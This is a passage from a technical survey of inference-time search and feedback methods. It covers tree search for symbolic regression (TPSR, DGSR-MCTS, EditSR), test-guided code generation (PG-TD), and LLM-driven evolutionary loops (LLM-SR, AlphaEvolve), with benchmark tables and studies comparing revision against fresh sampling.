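**Choosing among finished outputs** is the simplest approach and comes surprisingly close to the ideal. The KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 2.5 for 32 samples, so even a large N moves the outputs only moderately far. A softer version picks one of the N outputs at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) prove in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* that their variant, which drafts candidates with a smaller model to save time, approximates the ideal distribution. When Chittepu and colleagues compared methods for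 making answers both helpful and harmless without changing the weights, best-of-N did best. However, it can only choose a good output if one appears by chance among the samples.

**Completing partial outputs** gives an estimate of the value function based on real scores. Each completion is called a rollout. The number of model calls grows with the square of the length, because every token requires new completions of the rest of the output. Reusing completions reduces the number of calls. A single rollout is also a noisy estimate. If a token leads to success 10% of the time, one rollout will usually fail.

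**Predicting the score** moves most of the computation to training, when the predictor learns from many scored outputs. It is the only one of the four that can use a privileged score, because the references are available during training. If the predictor has to read each candidate token separately, rating the whole vocabulary takes tens of thousands of calls per generated token. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a predictor that rates all next tokens at once, so each generated token takes one call to the base model and one to the predictor. Mudgal and colleagues reduce the number of ratings by generating several blocks of tokens, keeping the block with the best predicted score and continuing from there. In their experiments, this matched the scores of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates.

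**Writing the result into the prompt** can give the model more information than a numerical score. A compiler message may show where an error is and what kind it is, but best-of-N can use it only to choose between programs. Welleck and colleagues conclude that revision works best when the feedback gives the model new information, and that results are mixed when a model criticises its own answer. If each critique and revision is as long as the original answer, three rounds of self-criticism take seven times as many output tokens as one answer. The revised outputs may not follow the ideal distribution, since the model can misread or ignore the feedback.

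Which method is most efficient depends on whether generating or scoring takes more resources. Welleck and colleagues compare best-of-1024 with a search that keeps 16 partial solutions and tries 64 continuations of each at every step. Both generate the same number of tokens, but if a solution has ten steps, the search makes 10,240 scoring calls instead of 1,024. The extra calls may be acceptable when the score is a quick calculation, but not when scoring requires running a long test suite or asking a person.

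Equation models such as NeSymReS and E2E cannot easily use written feedback, because they were trained on tables of numbers, not comments on earlier attempts. They can use the other three methods. Fit and size can be calculated exactly for a finished equation with fairly little compute, and equations are short enough that completing partial ones is practical without a learned predictor. Shojaee and colleagues took this approach in their tree search.

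## How does tree search bring fit and simplicity into the writing of equations?

With E2E as the base model, Shojaee and colleagues' tree search, TPSR, found equations that fit much better than those from sampling. A single setting controls the equations' length. Part of the improvement in fit may come from extra computation, though, and many of the better-fitting equations are still not the right ones.

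### Monte Carlo tree search

TPSR is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It suits decision processes in which the score comes only at the end. The search builds a tree whose root is the starting position. Each branch is a choice, and each node is the position that the choices so far have led to. *An Efficient and Generalizable Symbolic Regression Method for Time Series Analysis* (2024) lists four stages, which the search repeats many times:

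1. Selection: start at the root and follow the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: add one or more new nodes there.
3. Simulation: continue from the new node to the end with random choices, and calculate the score.
4. Backpropagation: update the records of all the nodes on the path back to the root.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression*, give the usual rule for selection. In state $s$, the search takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

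$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T_s}{T_{s,a}}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of earlier rounds that took this action, $T_s$ is the number of visits to the state, and $T_{s,a}$ is how many times the search took the action there. The first term is larger for actions that have worked well and the second for actions the search has rarely tried, with the constant $c$ balancing the two.

Choosing tokens at random works badly for equations. A random string of tokens is often not a valid formula, and valid ones vary so much in score that a few of them are little help in judging the node they started from. TPSR therefore uses the base model both to propose candidate tokens and to complete the equations, as an earlier system for writing programs did.

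### One round of TPSR

In TPSR's tree, each node is an equation, usually unfinished, and each branch adds a token. For selection, TPSR uses the formula

$$Q(s,a) + \beta \, P(a \mid s)\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1 + N(s')}}$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is the base model's probability for token $a$, $s'$ is the equation with that token added, and $N$ counts visits. The probability directs the search first to the tokens that the base model rates highly. $Q$ is now the highest score found so far after taking the token, instead of the average.

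When the search expands a node, it adds branches only for the $k$ most probable next tokens. This keeps the tree small and avoids most invalid formulas. It also means the search cannot find an equation that requires a token the base model ranks below the top $k$.

The base model then completes the equation by beam search with beam size $b$. BFGS fits the constants of each completed equation, and TPSR calculates the score

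$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \text{NMSE}} + \lambda \, e^{-l/L}$$

NMSE, the normalised error, is the mean squared error divided by the mean of the squared $y$ values. The length $l$ is the number of tokens, $L$ is the maximum length of 200, and $\lambda$ is the weight on simplicity.

Finally, TPSR gives the new node the highest score among its completions and raises $Q$ to that score on every branch along the path to the root where $Q$ is lower. It also records every equation it scores and returns the best one at the end. By default, $k$ is 3, $b$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and the search runs three rounds for each token.

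The four data points from the first section, for which the right formula was $x_1^2 + x_1x_2$, show how this works. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and that the base model gives the opening token `add` a probability of 0.7 and `mul` 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first two rounds could go like this:

| Round | New branch | Completed equation | Function | NMSE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `add` | `add mul x1 x1 mul x1 x1` | $2x_1^2$ | 0.077 | 1.025 |
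| 2 | `mul` | `mul x1 add x1 x2` | $x_1(x_1+x_2)$ | 0 | 1.098 |

Round 1 produces the same equation as greedy decoding. With a beam size of 1, following the most probable token always produces the greedy equation, so new equations come only from less probable tokens. Round 2 finds the right formula, and its score becomes the best at the root.

Both branches now exist, so in the third round the search chooses between them. The root has had two visits and each branch one, which makes the square root 0.59. The formula gives `add` a value of 1.025 + 0.7 × 0.59 = 1.44 and `mul` 1.098 + 0.2 × 0.59 = 1.22. The search therefore returns to `add`, even though `mul` has the better score, because the base model rates `add` much more highly. This uses a round on the lower-scoring branch, but the correct equation is already on the list.

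Much of this work is repetitive, so TPSR has two caches. The first stores the $k$ most probable next tokens for each partial equation that the base model has processed. The second stores completed equations and is used when the beam size is 1. For example, if a later round reaches `mul x1`, the base model would again complete it to `mul x1 add x1 x2`, so TPSR reads the equation from the cache instead. Together, the caches reduce the running time by about 28% without affecting the results, and most of that reduction comes from the second cache.

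### How much fit is worth a token?

Suppose one equation has a normalised error of 0.01 and 20 tokens, and another has an error of 0.001 and 120 tokens. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first scores 0.9901 + 0.0905 = 1.081 and the second scores 0.9990 + 0.0549 = 1.054, so the shorter equation ranks higher in the search. With $\lambda = 0$, the scores are 0.990 and 0.999, so the longer one ranks higher.

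The formula also penalises each extra token. For an equation of 50 tokens that already fits well, one more token lowers the second term by about 0.0004 if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and by about 0.004 if $\lambda$ is 1. The token is worth adding only if it reduces the normalised error by at least that much. TPSR's length penalty can therefore outweigh a real difference in fit, unlike NeSymReS's, which is tiny.

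The score has a weakness because NMSE, unlike R², compares the error with the size of the $y$ values instead of their spread. Suppose half of the values are 99 and the other half 101. A formula that always returns 100 has an R² of 0, but its normalised error is only 0.0001. If the constant takes three tokens and $\lambda = 0.1$, this formula scores 1.098, while a perfect formula of 20 tokens scores 1.090. The search will therefore favour the constant formula unless someone subtracts the mean from such data first.

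### Better fits from the same weights

Shojaee and colleagues compared TPSR with ordinary sampling from E2E on three groups of problems from SRBench, a standard benchmark for symbolic regression. Feynman has 119 equations from physics, Strogatz has 14 from dynamical systems, and the black-box group has 57 data sets with no known formula. They reserved a quarter of each data set for testing. The table gives the share of problems with a test R² above 0.99 for Feynman and Strogatz, and the test R² for the black-box group, with the average number of nodes in brackets.

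| | Feynman | Strogatz | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E with sampling | 0.848 (50.7) | 0.357 (50.1) | 0.864 (82.8) |
| TPSR, λ = 0 | 0.952 (84.4) | 0.928 (82.8) | 0.938 (129.9) |
| TPSR, λ = 0.1 | 0.949 (57.2) | 0.785 (56.1) | 0.945 (95.7) |
| TPSR, λ = 0.5 | 0.924 (50.0) | 0.714 (47.0) | 0.931 (82.6) |
| TPSR, λ = 1 | 0.916 (47.2) | 0.571 (43.4) | 0.924 (79.4) |

At the recommended setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, TPSR fits far better than sampling in all three groups, but its equations are 12% to 16% larger. The results for $\lambda = 0.5$ are better evidence that the search improves both fit and simplicity, because TPSR fit better there with slightly smaller equations in every group. The largest gain was on Strogatz, which has only 14 problems, so the rise from 0.357 to 0.785 is a rise from 5 problems to 11.

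One Feynman problem has the true formula $2x_0(1 - \cos(x_1x_2))$. Sampling from E2E produced an equation that used the cosine of a weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its R² was 0.453. TPSR's equation also included the product $x_1x_2$ inside the cosine, and its R² was 1.0. The separate $x_1$ and $x_2$ terms were still there, but they don't hurt the fit if their constants are close to zero.

The gain was smaller on 400 synthetic equations from the same generator as E2E's training data. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the share with an R² above 0.99 rose from 0.640 to 0.708, while equation size barely changed (from 39.8 to 40.3 nodes). One would expect a smaller gain here if feedback mainly corrects the base model's probabilities, since these are already most reliable on problems like its training data.

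On these equations, favoring simplicity lowers accuracy under a stricter measure. An equation counts as accurate only if its relative error stays within a tolerance at every test point left after the worst 5% of predictions are dropped.

| Tolerance | E2E with sampling | TPSR, λ = 0 | TPSR, λ = 0.1 | TPSR, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.472 | 0.550 | 0.514 | 0.439 |
| 1% | 0.332 | 0.416 | 0.326 | 0.271 |
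| 0.1% | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.176 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, most of the gain in precision disappears, and with $\lambda = 1$ TPSR is less precise than sampling. This is because, once the error is small, removing the rest of it takes extra tokens, and the penalty on those tokens lowers the score more than the better fit raises it.

Leaving out the penalty leads to overfitting. On black-box data, the equations for $\lambda = 0$ were a third larger than those for $\lambda = 0.1$ but fit the test points slightly worse. Shojaee and colleagues also tested the synthetic equations on points spread up to 16 times as widely as the given ones. The equations for $\lambda = 0$ fit the given points best but did poorly once the spread exceeded 8 times that of the given points. When the researchers added noise to the Feynman data, TPSR's accuracy fell less than E2E's.

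The method also works when NeSymReS replaces E2E as the base model. On 52 Feynman equations with few variables, the share of good fits rose from 0.635 to 0.808 at $\lambda = 0.1$, while the average size stayed at 9.98 nodes. NeSymReS writes much shorter equations than E2E, so the search can improve the fit even when there is little excess length to remove.

Among the search settings, the number of rounds mattered most. Wider trees and larger beams also helped. Setting $\beta$ to 0 or raising it to 100 lowered accuracy on the Feynman problems. A value of 0 removes the incentive to explore. Any value between 0.1 and 10 worked well.

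### Equal numbers of candidates, unequal time

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that TPSR is slower than sampling, so it may have done better in the comparison only because it used more computation. To check this, they ran a separate test on Feynman data in which both methods generated the same number of complete equations, and TPSR was clearly more accurate. The feedback therefore makes each candidate more useful, but the test does not show which method is better in a given amount of time.

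Counting candidates overstates TPSR's compute in one respect, because its completions start from a partial equation and the base model has fewer tokens left to write. For a 30-token equation, three completions per token produce 90 candidates, but these take only about as many model calls as 45 full samples.

In other ways, the count favors TPSR. It leaves out the fitting of constants, which TPSR does for every equation it scores. In the main comparison, E2E drew ten samples from each of up to ten subsets of the data, sorted them, and refined only ten. Samples are also independent, so a computer can generate many at once, whereas each round of a tree search depends on the results of the one before. Shojaee and colleagues list parallel search as future work.

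But more time might not help sampling much. Kamienny, Lample and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression with Monte-Carlo-Tree-Search* that E2E's accuracy stops improving after about 50 samples. If so, TPSR would probably keep a good part of its advantage at equal time, particularly on problems unlike E2E's training data. A direct test would give both methods the same amount of time and let both fit the constants of every candidate.

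TPSR is faster than most methods that start from scratch. It typically scores around a hundred equations in around a hundred seconds. On black-box data with nine variables, it took about half an hour, while Operon, a leading genetic programming system, took three hours.

### A good fit is easier than the right formula

An R² above 0.99 is weaker evidence of success than it may seem. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, took an equation that E2E had written for one two-variable Feynman problem, kept its form, and refitted its 12 constants to the other two-variable problems. The average R² was 0.989, even though the form came from a different physical law. A cubic polynomial with ten constants averaged 0.996. The same test gave only 0.736 with three variables and 0.679 with four, so the right structure matters more there.

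Voigt and colleagues therefore also counted how often a method recovers the true formula, up to an added or multiplied constant. They used 144 known formulas from SRBench and compared TPSR with E2E and with PySR, a genetic programming system without a pre-trained model. In the table, "familiar range" means the range of input values on which E2E was trained, and "complexity" is the number of operators.

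| | E2E | TPSR | PySR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas recovered, data from the familiar range | 0% | 35% | 45% |
| Formulas recovered, data from outside it | 0% | 6% | 40% |
| R² on new points in the same range as the data | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| R² on points in a different range | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Operators per equation | 20.4 | 13.6 | 7.2 |

All the rows except the second use data from the familiar range. The rise from 0% to 35% is the strongest independent evidence for the search, because E2E and TPSR use the same weights. Voigt and colleagues attribute the rise to the preference for short equations. TPSR also fit new points from the same range better than any other method they tested. But PySR recovered more formulas, with about half as many operators, and an exhaustive search through small formulas matched TPSR's 35%.

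The search also works less well on longer formulas. TPSR recovered nearly 80% of formulas with up to four operators, about 40% of those with five to eight, and almost none of those with more than eight.

When the data came from an unfamiliar range, TPSR lost most of its advantage. Its R² on points in a different range fell to 0.24, below the 0.37 of E2E alone. The base model supplies every candidate token and completion, so the search has few good candidates to choose from when the model processes the table incorrectly. Unfamiliar equation structures are also a problem. In a test by Sato and Sato, TPSR produced more new structures than beam search but fit the data no better.

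### Searching over whole equations

Kamienny and colleagues built a different kind of search, DGSR-MCTS. Each node in its tree is a complete equation, and each branch is a mutation that adds to that equation, for example by replacing $x_2$ with $7x_3$ or $A$ with $A + B$. Because every equation is complete, the search can compute its fit directly and needs no rollouts.

A second model proposes the mutations based on the data and the current equation. To train it, the researchers took random equations apart piece by piece and had the model learn the steps in reverse. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but it outputs edits instead of whole equations.

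An equation's current fit turned out to be a poor guide to whether to extend it, because the fit may have to get worse before it can become very good. DGSR-MCTS instead uses a critic, a network that estimates how likely an equation is to lead to a solution, meaning an equation with an R² of at least 0.99. The selection rule combines the average of these estimates with the mutation model's probabilities. After every 1,000 rounds, the system trains the mutation model on the sequences of edits that led to solutions, updates the critic, and starts a new tree.

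Unlike TPSR, DGSR-MCTS also trains on its own successes during the search, which takes much more computation. On SRBench, the limit was 500,000 evaluated equations or 24 hours.

Building equations through a series of edits made a large difference on long equations. On problems with larger equations than those in its training, DGSR-MCTS solved 44.0% using mutations of about ten nodes, while a version that also trained on its successes but wrote the whole equation in one step solved 16.8%. On synthetic problems like those in training, the two versions solved 74.8% and 72.4%.

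Fitting the constants also raised the success rate on the larger equations, from 44.0% without fitting to 59.4% when BFGS refined only the best equation of each trial and 66.2% when it refined all of them. This may explain some of TPSR's advantage over sampling, since TPSR fits the constants of every equation it scores.

On black-box data, DGSR-MCTS reached a median R² of 0.846 with 41 nodes, compared with 0.797 and 61 nodes for E2E. On Feynman problems, it achieved a good fit 80% of the time, compared with 87% for E2E, but with 33 nodes instead of 121. These figures do not show whether DGSR-MCTS is better than TPSR, because the two papers measure fit and size differently. E2E's black-box score is 0.797 in the DGSR-MCTS paper and 0.864 in the TPSR paper.

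### Why the best score matters more than the average

DGSR-MCTS averages the values it passes up the tree, whereas TPSR keeps the maximum. Huang and colleagues argue for the maximum because the user wants one excellent equation, however bad the others are. An average undervalues a branch that only occasionally leads to an excellent result, as in the two-branch example from Zhou and colleagues. With the maximum, the search favors that branch after a single success.

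They also calculated how fast such a search can improve. Suppose the highest score in the best branch is $b$, and a completion has probability $\varepsilon^a$ of scoring within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. After $T$ completions, the expected distance between the best score found and $b$ shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/a}$, even if the search always chooses the right branch. They estimated that $a$ is between 4 and 6 for most problems in the Nguyen benchmark, a set of 12 short formulas. With $a = 5$, halving the distance takes 32 times as many completions.

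Better candidates can change this, though a better selection rule can't. Huang and colleagues therefore store the best equations found through each node and sometimes mutate them or exchange parts between them, as genetic programming does. This lowered $a$ to between 2 and 4 on most of the problems, and to below 2 on one. With $a = 2$, four times as many completions halve the distance.

With a budget of two million evaluations, their system recovered 93% of the Nguyen formulas and 71% of those in the Livermore benchmark, compared with 74% and 46% for PySR. An earlier combination of reinforcement learning and genetic programming did about as well, at 92% and 71%. Their system has no pre-trained model, so it must search from scratch for each new table. TPSR's rate of improvement is limited in the same way, but its base model gives it a better starting point.

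### Search methods since 2025

Several recent systems change what the search tree stores or how the search scores a node. *Neural-Guided Equation Discovery* (2025) follows the game-playing program AlphaZero. The branches of the tree are grammar rules for building an equation, and a critic estimates the value of each partial equation, so the search needs no rollouts.

Other systems use general language models, which can take a description of the problem as input along with the numbers. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), each node of the tree is a whole equation, which a language model refines to produce the next. Each equation's score is its error on validation data, which the search can calculate immediately and pass up the tree.

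*AutoSR* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and stores a research record in each node, containing an equation, the reasoning behind it, test results, and a review by a separate agent. A new node inherits its ancestors' records but not those of neighbouring branches, so competing explanations develop separately. The reviewer's score guides the search and can reflect requirements beyond fit and size, such as whether an equation behaves sensibly at extreme values.

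AutoSR recovered the true formula in all nine problems that Zhang and colleagues selected, including three that none of twelve published systems had solved. The researchers did not repeat the runs or test the system with parts removed. The result shows that the approach can work on hard problems, but not how much the tree search adds to what the language model could do alone.

*EditSR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid most of the search. NeSymReS first writes an equation, and a second model repairs it if the fit is poor. At each step, the repair model picks a position and either replaces a token or deletes, rewrites or inserts part of the equation. BFGS then fits the constants. The process stops when the error is low enough, when the repair model proposes no further change, or after about ten edits. Successful repairs usually took four to six edits.

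Li and colleagues trained the repair model by damaging correct equations at random and having it undo the damage. The score therefore has a smaller role than in TPSR. It is used to decide when to stop and which version to return, but not which edits to make.

On standard benchmarks, EditSR took an average of 17 seconds per problem, while TPSR took 174. When both used NeSymReS as the base model on Feynman problems, EditSR achieved a better fit on more problems and was much faster. The times exclude training the repair model, which TPSR does not need.

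The same experiments again show that an equation can fit well and still be wrong. Li and colleagues added one irrelevant variable to each problem. TPSR's equations still reached an R² of at least 0.999 in 74% of cases, but 70% of its equations used the irrelevant variable and only 10% matched the true formula. EditSR's equations reached that R² in 78% of cases, while 2% used the irrelevant variable and 62% matched the true formula. EditSR had an advantage because its training data included irrelevant variables. But TPSR's score also penalizes such variables very little, since using one adds only a few tokens and can slightly improve the fit to the given rows.

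## How is feedback used when the output is a program?

A program can match its reference almost exactly and still be useless. One programming exercise asks for a program that reads a word and prints an x for each letter. In Python, `print("x" * len(input()))` does this. With `+` in place of `*`, the program crashes, because Python can't add a number to text. A loop that prints one x at a time shares few tokens with the reference, yet it is correct. Researchers therefore score programs by running them on test cases, each with an input and the expected output.

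A tree search can use test results to choose tokens, much as TPSR uses fit to the data, or a system can add the results to the prompt and have the model write a new program. Most current systems add them to the prompt.

### Searching token by token

*Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced PG-TD, the earlier system for programs whose approach TPSR follows. The two systems differ mainly in how they score outputs. PG-TD scores a completed program by the share of public tests it passes, with no constants to fit and, by default, no preference for short programs. The final evaluation uses private tests, which the search does not use. The public-test score is coarser than an equation's fit. With ten tests it can take only 11 values, and a program with one bug may fail all ten, whereas an equation with slightly wrong constants still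 scores almost 1.

The main experiments used versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo fine-tuned on programming problems. They were tested on APPS, which has 5,000 test problems at three difficulty levels, and CodeContests, which has 165. The main baseline for PG-TD was sampling with filtering, which is best-of-N with the public tests as the score. The table shows the results for GPT-2 when each method could generate up to 256 programs per problem. The first number is the average percentage of private tests passed, and the number in brackets is the percentage of problems on which the program passed all of them.

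| | Beam search | Sampling with filtering | PG-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 12.0 (5.5) | 25.2 (13.8) | 26.7 (13.1) |
| APPS, interview | 9.6 (2.1) | 24.1 (5.7) | 24.9 (6.1) |
| APPS, competition | 5.0 (1.0) | 11.9 (2.3) | 12.9 (3.1) |
| CodeContests | 5.1 (0) | 20.4 (3.6) | 24.1 (4.8) |

Most of the improvement over beam search comes from using the tests at all. PG-TD's tree search adds between 0.8 and 3.7 points to the share of tests passed, and on CodeContests it fully solved eight problems instead of six. With 512 programs, the gap mostly narrowed, and sampling with filtering fully solved slightly more of the introductory and interview problems, while PG-TD stayed ahead on competition problems (4.0% against 2.4%).

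The search also worked with Codex, a stronger model. On 100 introductory problems, it fully solved 31%, compared with 14% for beam search. This comparison doesn't show how much the tree search would add to simple filtering.

A few tests are enough to guide the search. On 500 introductory problems, PG-TD fully solved 13.4% with three public tests and 14.8% with about ten, compared with 4.2% for beam search, which used none. Having Codex write the tests itself raised the share of problems solved on part of the HumanEval benchmark from 27% to 75%, although some of the tests were wrong. But passing the visible tests does not guarantee that a program is correct.

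PG-TD takes much more computation than a single beam search, because it completes and runs a program in almost every round. Caches like TPSR's reduced its running time by about 41%. On introductory problems, Zhang and colleagues found that PG-TD's programs passed more tests than those from sampling with filtering, given the same computation time. Sampling is easier to run in parallel, though, and they left a parallel version of PG-TD to future work.

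### Changing the goal without retraining

The same search can be used for other goals by changing the score. To get shorter programs, Zhang and colleagues added $0.1\,e^{-l/20}$ to the pass rate, where $l$ is the program's length in characters. The average length fell from 248 to 191 characters, and the pass rate fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. This length penalty is much weaker than TPSR's. For a program of 191 characters, the added term is less than 0.00001, so it does little more than break ties between programs that pass the same number of tests.

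They also rewarded comments, the explanatory notes in code. They capped this reward and combined it with the length penalty, because a reward that kept growing with the number of comment signs would lead the search to fill programs with meaningless comment lines. The average number of commented lines rose from 0.7 to 3.1, while the pass rate fell to 21.7%.

### Writing the result into the prompt

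PG-TD never gives its base model the test results. A model given the failing input, the expected value and the actual value might be able to identify the error.

In the simplest version, the prompt contains the problem, the failed program and its error message, and the model writes a corrected program. More elaborate systems store many programs and use the best ones as examples for the next attempt. This is a form of genetic programming in which a language model replaces random mutation.

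Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, applied the method to equations. A general language model, either GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, writes each equation as a short Python function. One of the test problems is to find the growth rate of *E. coli* bacteria from their population density, the concentration of nutrients, the temperature and the pH. A round works as follows:

1. The system builds a prompt from a description of the problem, the code that will score the answer, and two earlier equations. It asks for an improved version.
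2. The model writes four new functions, with placeholders for the constants.
3. An optimiser fits the constants of each function to the data. The system discards functions that crash or take more than 30 seconds.
4. The system scores each remaining function by its mean squared error and stores it if it beats the best one in its group.
5. The system draws two stored equations for the next prompt, favouring those with a small error and short code.

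The first prompt contains only a linear formula. Ten groups of equations develop separately to preserve variety. Every four hours, the system restarts the five worst groups from the best equations of the other five. The score influences the model mainly by determining which examples appear in its prompts.

The table compares LLM-SR with E2E, PySR and uDSR, a system that combines reinforcement learning with genetic programming. It gives the normalised squared error on points outside the range of the given data, so lower is better.

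| | Oscillator 1 | Oscillator 2 | Bacterial growth | Stress in aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 0.37 | 0.19 | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| PySR | 0.31 | 0.0098 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| uDSR | 0.0007 | 0.0015 | 5.46 | 0.18 |
| LLM-SR with Mixtral | 0.0002 | 0.029 | 0.0037 | 0.095 |
| LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 | 0.0005 | 0.00004 | 0.026 | 0.052 |

LLM-SR ran for about 2,500 rounds and the search-based systems for over two million, but a round that calls a language model takes far more computation than one step of genetic programming. LLM-SR also had a description of the problem in words, which the other systems lacked, and its accuracy dropped considerably without it.

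Other experiments on the second oscillator show what the feedback contributed. With GPT-3.5, the error on new points within the familiar range was about 0.0000002 for the full system, 0.10 when the model sampled equations without the loop, and 0.38 when the model had to write the constants itself. On this problem, fitting the constants therefore mattered at least as much as revising the equations.

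Shojaee and colleagues designed new problems for LLM-SR because language models seem to have memorised the Feynman equations. GPT-3.5 often wrote the exact formula in its first response, before any feedback. *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a later benchmark of 239 tasks, is also designed to rule out memorisation. The best method at its release reached only 31%.

### Evolving larger programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for programs of up to hundreds of lines. The user supplies a working program and code that scores it. In each round, a Gemini model reads the current program, its scores and several earlier programs, then writes changes, usually as pairs of old and new code. The system applies the changes, runs the new program and stores it with its scores.

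AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for this type of algorithm was 49, from Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and faster code that shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

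A loop like this can reach programs that the model would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a good program needs three changes in a fixed order, and the model makes each correct change in 1% of its attempts. The chance of making all three in one attempt is about one in a million. If the loop keeps each improvement, it takes about 100 attempts per change, or 300 in total. But this works only if each change raises the score by itself. AlphaEvolve's program for matrix multiplication went through 15 rounds of changes.

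To test whether building on earlier programs helps, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program every time instead of its earlier successes. With the same compute budget, this version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

### Token-level search or whole-program revision

The two approaches give the model different information and make different demands on the system around it.

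| | Token-level search | Whole-program revision |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The problem and the program so far | The problem and earlier programs, with scores or error messages |
| What the system needs from the model | Next-token probabilities at every step | Finished text |
| Cost of one attempt | Writing the rest of the program and running it | Reading earlier programs, writing a new program or a set of changes, and running the result |

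Long programs are a particular problem for token-level search. If the search completed the program for each of three candidates at every token, a 1,000-token program would take about 1.5 million model calls, as many as writing 1,500 programs of that length. PG-TD avoids this by limiting the number of completions, but it can then explore alternatives at only some tokens. A model that revises the whole program can change any line in one attempt.

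Running the program can take more computation than writing it. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing per candidate. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each candidate took about five hours on one graphics processor. When evaluation is this slow, a system can't practically run a test for every candidate token.

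Current code systems therefore mostly work with whole programs. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes independent sampling, repeated revision and combinations of the two. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists revision loops for 3D modelling, database tuning and compiler settings. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it for hard optimisation problems.

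### Is revision better than another attempt?

A revision loop gives the model extra attempts as well as feedback, so comparing it with a single attempt overstates the value of the feedback. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two effects. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder tried 378 short programming tasks and got up to eight more attempts at each task they failed the first time. The table gives the percentage of all tasks solved, including those solved on the first attempt.

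| What the prompt added to the problem | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Nothing (a fresh sample) | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the error first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, feedback appears to raise the first attempt's score by 12.2 points, but fresh samples scored another 6.1 points higher and used about half as many output tokens. Showing the model the test output made no measurable difference compared with telling it only that the attempt had failed.

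Including the failed program in the prompt seems to cause the harm. When it was included, 33% to 68% of the models' retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh samples. Adding solutions to other tasks had no clear effect, so a longer prompt was not the cause. Across six configurations from two model families, the harm was smaller when the model's first attempts were better. At 7B, the differences between the methods were too small to be reliable.

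Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found results more favourable to revision in larger models. Each model had up to five attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval problems, either revising its program after an error or drawing fresh samples. Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems with fresh samples (79.9% against 76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B solved more with revision (93.3% against 90.9%), as did Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), while Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. The difference for the 70B model is only four problems, and the revisions used greedy decoding while the fresh samples used a temperature of 0.8.

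Arimbur also reports that revision used fewer tokens than sampling, for example 112,000 instead of 231,000 for the 70B model. But revision stopped at the first success, while the count for sampling covers five programs for every problem. If sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have used perhaps 60,000 to 85,000 tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show that revision uses fewer tokens when tests are available.

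The value of an error message depends on the type of error. In Arimbur's tests, the models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name identifies what to fix, while a wrong answer may mean that the model misunderstood the problem. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites an earlier finding that repeated revision can do worse than sampling on competition problems for this reason. *Dr. Boot* (2025) compared revision with drawing twice as many samples and found that revision rarely did better on short tasks, but came close on APPS and sometimes did better.

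Longer searches like AlphaEvolve's should benefit more from feedback, because a score that rises gradually can reward partial progress, but simple methods are hard to beat even there. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method, which showed the model randomly chosen earlier working programs regardless of score, matched or beat it on six.

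ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so chance may have affected the count. The budget may also have been too small for some problems. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, none of the three methods found an arrangement of more than 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve had found one of 593, probably with a much larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger budgets, citing later work on theorem proving in which a simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

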